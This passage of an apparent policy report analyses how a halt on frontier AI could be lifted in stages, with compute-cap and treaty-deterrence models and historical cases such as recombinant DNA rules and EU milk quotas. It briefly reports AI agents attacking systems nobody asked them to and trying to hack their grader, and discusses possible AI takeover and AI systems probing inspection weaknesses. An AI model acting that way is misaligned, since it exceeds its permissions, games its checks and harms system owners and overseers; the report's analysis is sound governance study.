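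This evidence also counts against a hardware-led ramp. If the value of an algorithm rises with scale, the forbidden methods become more valuable each time the stock of compute grows, and anyone who broke the deal in 2040 would have both the larger stock and the more valuable methods. However, those experiments were tiny by current standards, and the pattern may not continue at the frontier.

Some readers worried that someone might discover an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. Publishing it would be disastrous. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than frontier systems use seem to be rare. A software-led ramp would be more likely to produce one, because it encourages the search for efficient methods.

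#### Reversibility

Davidson's main reason for starting with software is that governments could reverse the decision more easily. They could build more chips later if they held hardware back and then found that they could not align more efficient systems. But if they built the chips first and then found that they could not enforce the deal, they would have to destroy very expensive data centres and factories, whose owners would resist. Since people will learn a lot about alignment and verification over the decade, he would begin with the choice that keeps both options available.

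The argument is persuasive about chips, but it leaves out that a software-led ramp is also partly irreversible, because nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked. One reader made a similar point about the plan's publication rule, which governments could repeal without getting the secrets back. Switching to hardware would also take time. Governments that had banned new chip factories might wait half a decade for large amounts of new compute. They could shorten the wait by keeping some factories ready but idle, though those factories would be a kind of overhang.

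### Plans that restrict chips further

In the AI Futures Project's LessWrong discussion, a staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, suggested a variant called Plan A*. It would keep much of Plan A but heavily restrict the supply of compute instead of trying to control algorithms. Algorithms would still improve, but much more slowly, because researchers need chips for experiments. The commenter thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

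Barnett found that even very strict compute caps would have allowed about half of past innovations, which gives some reason for caution. But a variant that reduced the total supply of chips might slow research more than a cap on individual projects. Neither Barnett nor the commenter estimated how much this would slow algorithmic progress.

Another reader wanted governments to dismantle the chip supply chain by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories, and the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and by dispersing the teams that know how to build them. If the deal then collapsed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, during which they could negotiate another. The reader thought regulators were far more likely to succeed at controlling machines than ideas, but expected the financial crash to be perhaps two or three times as bad as the one Plan A's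 initial halt would cause.

One author called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A" but objected that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would have little influence in a world full of legal data centres, might lead the field in a world that had destroyed most of its chips. By 2040 the project might have improved its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude and be a few years from automating AI research, while official talks on how to restart made no progress. The reader replied that such a project would struggle to replace its chips as they wore out, and that even a powerful AI would find it harder to take control in a world with few robots or data centres.

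Another commenter pointed out that the full shutdown in Plan S would also build up an overhang if chip factories and chip research continued. They proposed reducing the number of chips and factories and banning research into more efficient chips. Hidden chips might also become rarer over time as they broke or their owners gave them up, so development could later restart with much less compute in the world. That would make a very long halt safer to end, but its supporters would still have to keep the agreement together for decades, and the authors estimate about a 50% chance of keeping it together for even ten years.

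## Whether a gradual restart survives competition

A government can cap AI development on its own territory, but rivals abroad may continue at full speed. How long the United States could hold back alone depends on how far behind China is and how quickly China would close the gap. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads in raw capability by about four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether.

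If American companies paused, China would take longer to catch up than the number of months it is behind, because much of its progress comes from copying. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. During a pause, Chinese companies would gradually run out of things to copy and have to close the rest of the gap with their own research. An American slowdown would therefore slow China somewhat too.

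Access to American hardware also helps China keep up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic thinks China has stayed close partly by using smuggled chips and American computing power in foreign data centres. Anthropic wants democratic countries to defend their lead in chips. An analysis it cites projects that Huawei, a Chinese chip maker, will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

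Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* turns the effect of copying into a formula. Let G be the capability gap when the leader stops, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. If a is constant,

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

If a follower is six months behind and needs 12 months, copying must provide about 80% of its progress at the start. The share rises to 94% if the lead is four months and falls to 58% if it is eight months. Nobody has measured this share directly. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's estimates, which are judgments.

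A leader could gain time by making copying harder. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3. Security against theft may therefore gain more time than chip controls, though Gan does not compare how much each would cost or how feasible each would be for governments.

### Slowing down without stopping

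A year would not be enough for a long pause followed by a ramp lasting several years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes slowing down without stopping. He gives two reasons for this view. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some at the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the whole internet.

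He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company, which Anthropic has committed to without waiting for others.
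- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek a deal with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

If the AI Futures Project is right about China, the United States acting alone could gain at most the year or two that Amodei wants, and possibly less. A slowdown could last longer than a halt because the leader would keep advancing, but the follower would still close some of the gap. Amodei's third step may therefore be necessary, not just desirable.

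In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to improve later models. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which cites Reuters, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

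In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short and supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, and six 90-day waits about 18 months. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

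Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race. He would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down, so the pace of the restart would depend largely on China.

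Gan's results suggest that the slowest pace that keeps the lead is not always the safest. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe when the leader adopts a rule and the follower keeps racing. It starts from the AI Futures Project's pessimistic example, in which one country's full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk. In the first column of results, whichever country finishes its takeoff first ends the danger from the other, for instance by stopping its programme. In the second, both countries complete their takeoffs.

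| Leader's policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 97% |

A research share of 0.85% is about the lowest that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes. This share is much worse than 5% if finishing first ends the danger, because the follower spends longer near the frontier with weaker safety research, but it is better than 5% if the follower's takeoff will be completed anyway, because the follower gains more time for its own safety research.

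The risk ceiling and the rule about older models lower the risk from the leader's own AI. But if finishing first ends the danger, they raise the global risk, because they slow the leader most at high capability, where the follower can catch up. A gradual restart that slows near dangerous capability would have the same weakness if only one country adopted it.

### Why a joint pause becomes harder to sustain

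According to a Fudan University summary, an Anthropic report reached a similar conclusion about companies: a pause would need verified participation by laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China.

Suppose both countries pause, continue their safety research and allow inspections. The capability gap stays the same, but chips keep accumulating, so the later the follower secretly restarts, the more computing power it has to close the gap. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. The leader's response window, the time it has to act after a secret restart, also shrinks, even though its visible lead has not changed.

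A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret restart at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they discover it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts too and both end up in an open race. Gan values continued cooperation at 2.5 for each country, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

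3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, which means m ≥ 0.383/w

Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Will both countries pay? |
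|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating but would cost more than cooperation is worth. The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
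|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on copying | Never holds |

Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart.

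Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The deterrence is also weak, since a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery in time. In the model, cheating benefits a country only because a temporary lead counts as valuable in itself. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would finish its takeoff first.

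The threat to resume racing also has to be believable. Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the full simulation, in which racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then at first prefer to keep waiting, even after catching the follower cheating. Cooperation holds only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, to month 10.4. The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any of these dates, because it follows from chips accumulating while capability stands still.

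### What a jointly rising cap would change

In Gan's model, which covers a pause, scheduling an earlier restart is one possible remedy for the shrinking window. A cap that rises in both countries could begin before the window became too short. It might then lengthen the window, depending on how fast it rose.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the cap covers all research compute, and a cheating country can secretly use c times as much as the cap allows. Under Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, it advances √c times as fast as a country that complies. It gains a lead worth a year of permitted progress in

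12/(√c − 1) months

If available compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year during a two-year pause, it will reach 16 times what the cap allows. The table shows how long a cheater would need to gain that lead under caps that rise at different rates.

| Years after the restart | Cap rises 0.9 OOM a year | Cap rises 0.6 OOM a year | Cap rises 0.3 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
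| 2 | 12 months | 4 months | 1.7 months |
| 4 | No advantage | 4 months | 0.8 months |

The calculation overstates the danger, because no country could secretly use all its chips. It also understates the value of a year's lead under the faster caps, because they permit more progress each year. Still, a cap that catches up with available hardware gives each side more time to respond than one that rises too slowly. Having less time to respond is a serious drawback of slowing down near dangerous capability, unless governments also limit the supply of chips.

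A rising cap would also let the compliant country keep advancing. In Gan's model, a leader never loses its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. The follower depends so heavily on copying that the leader needs to use only about 0.86% of its compute on capability research to stay ahead. If the two countries were nearly equal, this protection would disappear, because the cheater's own research would be as productive as the leader's and would use far more compute.

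On the other hand, a ramp would probably be harder to check than a pause. Under a full pause, any large training run breaks the rules. Under a ramp, inspectors have to distinguish a permitted run from one that is slightly too large or that a developer has split into smaller ones. If this made monitoring a quarter more expensive in Gan's pause example, both countries would need a window of about 8.6 months, and cooperation would end around month 12 instead of month 18.9. A ramp might make cooperation more valuable by letting people use better AI sooner, but each increase in the limit would also bring new dangers.

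The countries would have to agree on whose cap rises fastest. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual agreement. A common ceiling, as in Plan A, would remove China's disadvantage. But Tom Davidson's Forethought post warns that China would also gain access to published American algorithms and get much closer in compute, so if the deal then collapsed, China would be more likely to win the race than it is today. Gan finds that evenly matched countries have less time to respond to cheating, so terms that make China more willing to sign could also make the agreement harder to enforce.

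### Hidden chips and cheaper training

Both countries would also have to worry about undeclared chips. Plan A estimates that about 1.5% of AI chips would remain secret. Under Gan's square-root rule, a project with 1.5% of the world's research compute would advance at about 12% of the speed of one with all of it. That is close to the speed of Gan's follower, whose own research is as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Legal developers could stay ahead of such a project if they kept advancing, but not if they were paused indefinitely.

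If the legal stock of chips grew a hundredfold and the number of hidden chips stayed the same, the hidden chips' share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.015%. Plan A's growing supply of chips would therefore make a secret project less important, but it would also make an open collapse more dangerous.

Better algorithms would have the opposite effect. A project with 1.5% of the chips needs a 67-fold improvement in training efficiency to match what all the chips could do at the start. If efficiency triples each year, that takes 3.8 years. If restrictions on research held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than ten years.

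Barnett warns that governments may lose all ability to restrain AI. Like Bostrom, he thinks dangerous training could eventually take little enough compute to run on consumer hardware. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small, unmonitored clusters. Governments that expect a prohibition may stockpile chips beforehand, so a long public debate about a cap could increase the hidden stock.

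Barnett considers some of these changes easier to reverse than others. A government could reduce companies' political influence or improve monitoring of data centres, but making people forget an algorithm or withdrawing a dangerous model after release would be almost impossible. He sees no clear warning before the point of no return, and advises governments to begin tracking chips now. He thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research as well.

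This gives a ramp a deadline that nobody can predict. The cap has to reach a level where it can be safely removed before training becomes too cheap for the cap to be enforced. A country that stretched its ramp over 20 years to gain more time for safety might find that the cap had stopped working after ten.

### Threatening to destroy data centres

Plan A relies on a stronger threat than the threat of an open race. It proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could destroy the other's AI data centres if the other broke the deal. American companies would put nearly all their data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese companies would put theirs in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running.

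Davidson doubts that this would work, partly because the rival might not detect a violation in time. He thinks an intelligence explosion could take two weeks, or even less than a day, with the compute that Plan A stores up. By the time inspectors were certain, the explosion might be over, or the cheater might have copied its models and algorithms elsewhere. The cheater could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspections. He suggests that developers build safeguards against this use into AI systems everywhere, but notes that people improving the inspections also have to study their weaknesses.

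Even if a country discovered cheating promptly, it might not be able to destroy the cheater's data centres promptly. The cheater could prepare to defend them or secretly disable the mechanism that shuts down its chips. Davidson would therefore ban each country's armed forces from the area around its data centres, and perhaps from the host country and its neighbours. Additional powers would make the arrangement more complicated. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them if Europe cheated, and China and Europe might cheat together.

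Davidson's greatest concern is that a government might choose not to carry out its threat to destroy a rival's data centres. China might leave American data centres alone because it expects the United States to destroy Chinese ones in return, just as a nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. Nor would the destruction help China win a later race. In Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%. But each country also keeps some chips in protected storage, and the United States has 80% of those chips while China has 8%. If everything outside storage were destroyed, China would have a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half.

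The destruction would also have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which under Plan A would be most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against an order to destroy so much.

Barnett is more hopeful about enforcement in general. He thinks leaders who fear AI enough to restrain their own companies would probably also fear it enough to act against a violator. Davidson would reply that the threat of enforcement has to remain believable for a decade or more, while presidents change and public support may fade. A government that no longer feared misaligned AI would see little reason to destroy its own economy to stop a rival.

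As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval as the stored compute grows. This would prevent hesitation but make false alarms extremely damaging. If such a system had a 1% chance each year of acting by mistake, it would have nearly a 10% chance of needlessly wrecking most of the world's industry over a decade. Governments would also have to trust AI with this decision while Plan A holds AI back because people do not yet trust it enough.

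A ramp with fewer stored chips would need a less extreme threat to enforce it. An intelligence explosion would be slower, so governments would have more time to confirm a violation, and they could respond by destroying or switching off a smaller part of the economy. This is another reason to consider Davidson's alternative of letting algorithms advance while hardware is held fixed, although better algorithms would also help secret projects.

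### Agreements between companies

Companies in the same country that agree to slow down together may face antitrust lawsuits. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it that day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic and the other three companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide.

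The plaintiffs' complaint concerns a private agreement. They do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A cap that companies negotiated among themselves could be more exposed to such a claim than the public statements in this case, because the companies would have to agree on specific numbers. A cap set by law would largely avoid this problem.

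The companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei wrote that the government should mediate discussions between companies or at least make them possible, through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. They may have had different activities in mind. Companies can share safety test results without agreeing on how fast to develop AI, but a voluntary ramp requires such an agreement, which a waiver limited to safety conversations might not cover.

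An exemption would also leave open who should set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. A limit that held every company to the same rate of growth would tend to keep the leader ahead, even if the leader's chief executive proposed it sincerely. Smaller companies would have more reason to trust a schedule that a government had set after hearing from all of them.

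### Pressure to raise the cap early

No company has yet faced a rising cap on AI compute, so the evidence about how companies would lobby against one is indirect. Barnett expects AI companies to oppose restraint as they already oppose other regulation. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from building it. Investors have also paid for data centres on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. Companies could use their own AI systems to influence public opinion, and Barnett cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

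Publishing the schedule in advance could reduce this pressure. Companies that know the cap will quadruple in six months have less reason to fight for its complete repeal than companies facing a ban with no end date. With a published schedule, companies can plan purchases and tell investors when new models will arrive. A schedule can also be designed so that a government whose aims stay the same has no reason to abandon it later.

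But a visible schedule also lets companies buy hardware before each increase and then complain that it is idle. Suppose a company has $10 billion of chips that will last four years and cannot use them until the cap rises. Each month of waiting costs it about $200 million, so it could profitably spend a great deal to bring the increase forward by even one month. The incentive is much weaker if the company can use the same chips to serve customers in the meantime.

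A visible schedule would probably weaken pressure to abolish the compute cap but create new pressure before each scheduled increase. Safety conditions would shift some of that pressure to the people who decide whether they have been met. A government could reduce these pressures by requiring the same evidence for an early increase as for a scheduled one, and by letting companies earn money from chips they are not yet allowed to use for training.

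Foreign competition is likely to be the companies' most effective argument for raising the cap early, and it may sometimes be correct. The AI Futures Project itself would relax its limit on risk if China sped up. But companies that want a higher cap have a reason to exaggerate their rivals' progress, and outsiders often cannot check what a foreign laboratory has achieved. A government could state in advance how small its country's lead would have to become before it raised the cap, and have its intelligence agencies or independent evaluators, rather than the companies, measure that lead.

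## What happened when other limits were lifted in stages

Evidence about how staged schedules work in practice has to come from outside AI. In the 1970s biologists halted some genetic experiments, then resumed them subject to safety conditions, under rules that the US government relaxed as evidence came in. Two quota systems followed a calendar instead. The European Union raised its milk quotas slightly each year before abolishing them in 2015, and rich countries phased out quotas on imported textiles between 1995 and 2005.

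### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different species, often so that a bacterium will copy it. Some biologists feared that *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, might pick up genes for tumours or drug resistance and spread them. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

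The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work in the field, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK), as Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

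| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports |
| EK1 | A standard strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, with about one bacterium in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory |
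| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed feeding tests in animals |

The guidelines prohibited a few experiments entirely. Of the rest, researchers could start the safer ones at once but had to wait for better facilities before starting the more dangerous ones. These were stepwise safety conditions like those discussed earlier, except that the steps depended on the type of experiment, not its size.

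The rules soon proved too strict, but NIH had no procedure for changing them. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. The National Library of Medicine says the guidelines included a provision for amendment, but according to Fredrickson, NIH promised frequent revisions without laying out how to make them.

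In June 1977 a workshop of experts concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn E. coli K-12 into a dangerous germ. NIH took another 18 months to issue looser rules. In that time it published two sets of proposals, held public hearings, assessed the environmental impact and considered 170 written comments. LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's advisory committee for this research, suggests in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the missing procedure may have done more harm than the strictness of the original rules.

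The revised guidelines fixed this. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee debated it in public and voted. NIH then made the final decision. Changes followed about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the main ones. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the rules.

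By then some of the scientists who had called for caution wanted to relax the guidelines further. David Baltimore, who had helped draft the 1974 letter, co-wrote a proposal to make them voluntary. The committee voted 17 to 3 for a different revision, which kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Walters estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most.

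This case is the best evidence that graded conditions can work. Research resumed within months, and officials relaxed the rules over several years without abandoning them. The case also shows that a government should decide how it will change a limit before imposing it. An AI regulator with no such procedure might keep a cap unchanged long after the evidence justified raising it, while the overhang grew.

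The restrictions also made it harder to find out how dangerous the research was. Fredrickson writes in the memoir that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". In 1977 opponents sued to stop an NIH study designed to measure those risks, but the court ruled for the government the following year. A cap on AI compute could create the same problem if researchers needed a slightly larger model to show that slightly larger models were safe. A government could set aside some compute for such experiments and supervise them more closely than ordinary training.

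Even after scientists had reached agreement, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called in 1976 for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of the members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed. People without technical training can evidently judge a restart condition, at least when experts have drafted it and they have time to question those experts.

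NIH had an easier task than an AI regulator would, for two reasons. First, it could withhold money from scientists who broke the rules, and private companies, which it did not fund, mostly chose to comply. AI companies do not depend on government grants. Second, the evidence turned out to be reassuring, so NIH never had to keep its rules in place for years against strong pressure while the evidence of danger grew, as an AI regulator might have to.

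### Milk quotas in the European Union

From 1984 the EU capped milk production with a quota for each member state, and producers paid a levy when their country exceeded it. In 2008 governments agreed to end the system on 1 April 2015 and to raise the quotas in the meantime to give farmers a "soft landing". Quotas rose by 2% in April 2008 and then by 1% a year for five years, about 7% in total. The European Commission had earlier argued for 2% a year, according to Agence Europe's *Commission recommends annual 2% rise in milk quotas until they expire* (2008).

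The European Commission's *Evolution of the market situation and the consequent conditions* (2010) describes a way to tell whether the landing would be soft. Where a quota really limits production, farmers can sell milk for more than the cost of producing another litre. The Commission calls the difference the quota rent:

quota rent = price of milk under the quota − marginal cost of production

Farmers will pay for extra quota as long as this rent is positive, so the market price of a quota shows how much the limit still restricts them. By 2010 the price had fallen to zero or close to it in most countries, and the EU as a whole was producing about 7% less milk than its quotas allowed. The Commission concluded that the soft landing was on track, except in a few countries that still exceeded their quotas, where quota prices had recently risen and a soft landing "may not be guaranteed".

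Regulators could apply the same test to a compute cap. If governments let companies trade their compute allowances, the price of an allowance would show how much the cap still restricted them, and regulators would not have to estimate the largest feasible training run. A price near zero would suggest that the cap had risen almost to the level companies would reach without it. But the price might also be low because companies expected the cap to end soon, so regulators would need to compare it with other evidence.

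The schedule was too slow for some countries, including Ireland. In 2013 Ireland's agriculture minister told parliament that the Commission had resisted attempts to reconsider the schedule (Oireachtas, 2013). The next year the minister said that the quota increases had not been enough for Ireland's growing production (Oireachtas, 2014).

The Commission's forecasts were too low. In 2010 it expected EU milk production in 2020 to be about 3% above the 2009 level, with a "very modest reaction" to the end of quotas. Weeks before abolition, it still thought production was unlikely to explode, according to Agence Europe's *Ending of milk quotas does not worry Commission* (2015). Deliveries to dairies rose by 7.7% between 2013 and 2015, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Exceptional support for EU milk producers in 2014–2016* (2021). The price of milk, which had usually been between 28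 and 35 cents a kilogram, peaked in early 2014 and then fell to about 26 cents before recovering from mid-2016. The next table uses yearly totals from the European Court of Auditors.

| Year | Deliveries to dairies (million tonnes) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 141.9 | +0.7% |
| 2014 | 148.9 | +4.9% |
| 2015 (quotas end in April) | 152.8 | +2.6% |
| 2016 | 153.4 | +0.4% |
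| 2017 | 156.0 | +1.7% |

The end of quotas explains only part of this. The largest increase came in 2014, while quotas were still in force. CAP Reform's *Is the removal of quotas responsible for the increase in EU milk production in 2015?* points out that quotas did not rise that year. Good weather and high prices had encouraged farmers to produce more. Then Russia, which had bought about 14% of EU dairy exports by value, banned them in August 2014, and growth in Chinese imports slowed. EU milk prices had already been following world prices since 2006, according to *The end of milk quotas*. Czechia had the largest increase from 2013 to 2015, at 25.6%, though the Commission had found that quotas no longer limited production in most of the newer member states.

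Abolition seems to have mattered more in Ireland and the Netherlands. Irish deliveries rose by 18.0% from 2013 to 2015. In 2016, when prices were at their lowest, deliveries rose by 4.1% in Ireland and 7.4% in the Netherlands, but by just 0.4% across the EU. The schedule was therefore much less gradual for the producers it had restricted most than for the EU as a whole. Raising a compute cap might have the same effect if regulators judged the pace by the industry average, because the few companies with far more chips than the cap let them use would increase their compute use the most.

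The Netherlands had to impose a new limit after the milk quota was abolished, because its dairy herd grew so quickly that phosphate from manure exceeded the national ceiling of 172.9 million kilograms. The government and the industry agreed to cut the herd by 160,000 livestock units, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Phosphate reduction plan* (2019). Tradable rights now limit how much phosphate each dairy farm may produce, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Phosphate rights trading system* (2019). The number of dairy cows fell by more than 190,000, or 11%, in 2017 and 2018, according to the Irish Examiner's *Dutch dairy cull reduces phosphate output*. The milk quota had also been limiting pollution, though that was not its purpose. A compute cap might similarly hide a shortage of evaluators or weak security at data centres until the cap rose.

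In 2010 the Commission suggested that it could pay farmers to reduce deliveries if the market became seriously unbalanced. It did not adopt such an emergency scheme until September 2016, and production had already started to fall by the time the scheme took effect.

Critics also blamed the schedule for problems it probably did not cause. In a European Parliament (2012) debate, Marc Tarabella, speaking for the Socialist group, said the 1% yearly quota increases had led to the milk crisis of 2009. But EU deliveries fell by 0.6% that year and remained well below the quotas, so higher quotas can hardly have flooded the market. Any accident during an AI ramp might likewise turn people against the ramp, even if the ramp did not cause it.

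### Textile quotas

For decades the United States, European countries and Canada limited imports of clothing and cloth from developing countries. The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing, which took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in January 1995, gave them ten years to stop. At each stage, an importing country had to bring a share of its textile trade, measured by 1990 import volume, under ordinary trade rules and let its remaining quotas grow faster.

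| Date | Share of 1990 import volume freed | Increase in the growth rate of remaining quotas |
|---|---|---|
| January 1995 | At least 16% | 16% |
| January 1998 | At least 17% | 25% |
| January 2002 | At least 18% | 27% |
| January 2005 | The remaining 49% | All quotas end |

The schedule left almost half of the trade until the last day. In practice it left more, because importing countries could choose which products to free at each stage. Each stage had to include some yarn, fabric, made-up textiles and clothing, but the agreement's list contained many products that these countries had never restricted. The United States and the EU met their early targets largely with those products and, until 2005, kept most of the quotas that actually limited trade.

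The faster growth of the remaining quotas did little to loosen the tightest ones, because the agreement raised each quota's growth rate by a percentage of its existing rate. A quota growing by 6% a year before 1995 would grow by about 7% a year, then 8.7%, then 11%, and would more than double in ten years. With a starting rate of 1%, annual growth would stay below 2%, and the quota would expand by only about 16% over the decade.

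China joined the WTO at the end of 2001, so it benefited from only the last few years of the agreement. Its clothing industry had grown far beyond what its quotas let it sell. When the quotas ended in January 2005, its exports of some types of clothing to the United States and Europe multiplied within months. China's terms of entry to the WTO allowed importers to restrict its textiles again until the end of 2008, and the United States and the EU both did. In June 2005 the EU and China agreed to limit growth in ten groups of products until the end of 2007. European retailers had already ordered more than the new limits allowed, and tens of millions of garments sat in ports until a further deal in September. In November the United States reached its own agreement with China, covering 2006 to 2008.

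This is the clearest case of a gradual schedule that ended in an abrupt change. The importers followed the rules, but the rules measured progress by the volume of trade freed, not by how much each quota restricted it. A government could make the same mistake with AI by first lifting limits on small training runs or older chips, which few leading developers want to use for frontier models. To avoid this, regulators would have to choose the steps themselves and ensure that each one raises the limit that actually restricts the largest developers.

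The size of the increases matters too, as in the gap-closing formula. China's quotas grew every year, but its export capacity grew faster, so the planned increases did not prevent the surge.

### A search for overhangs in technology

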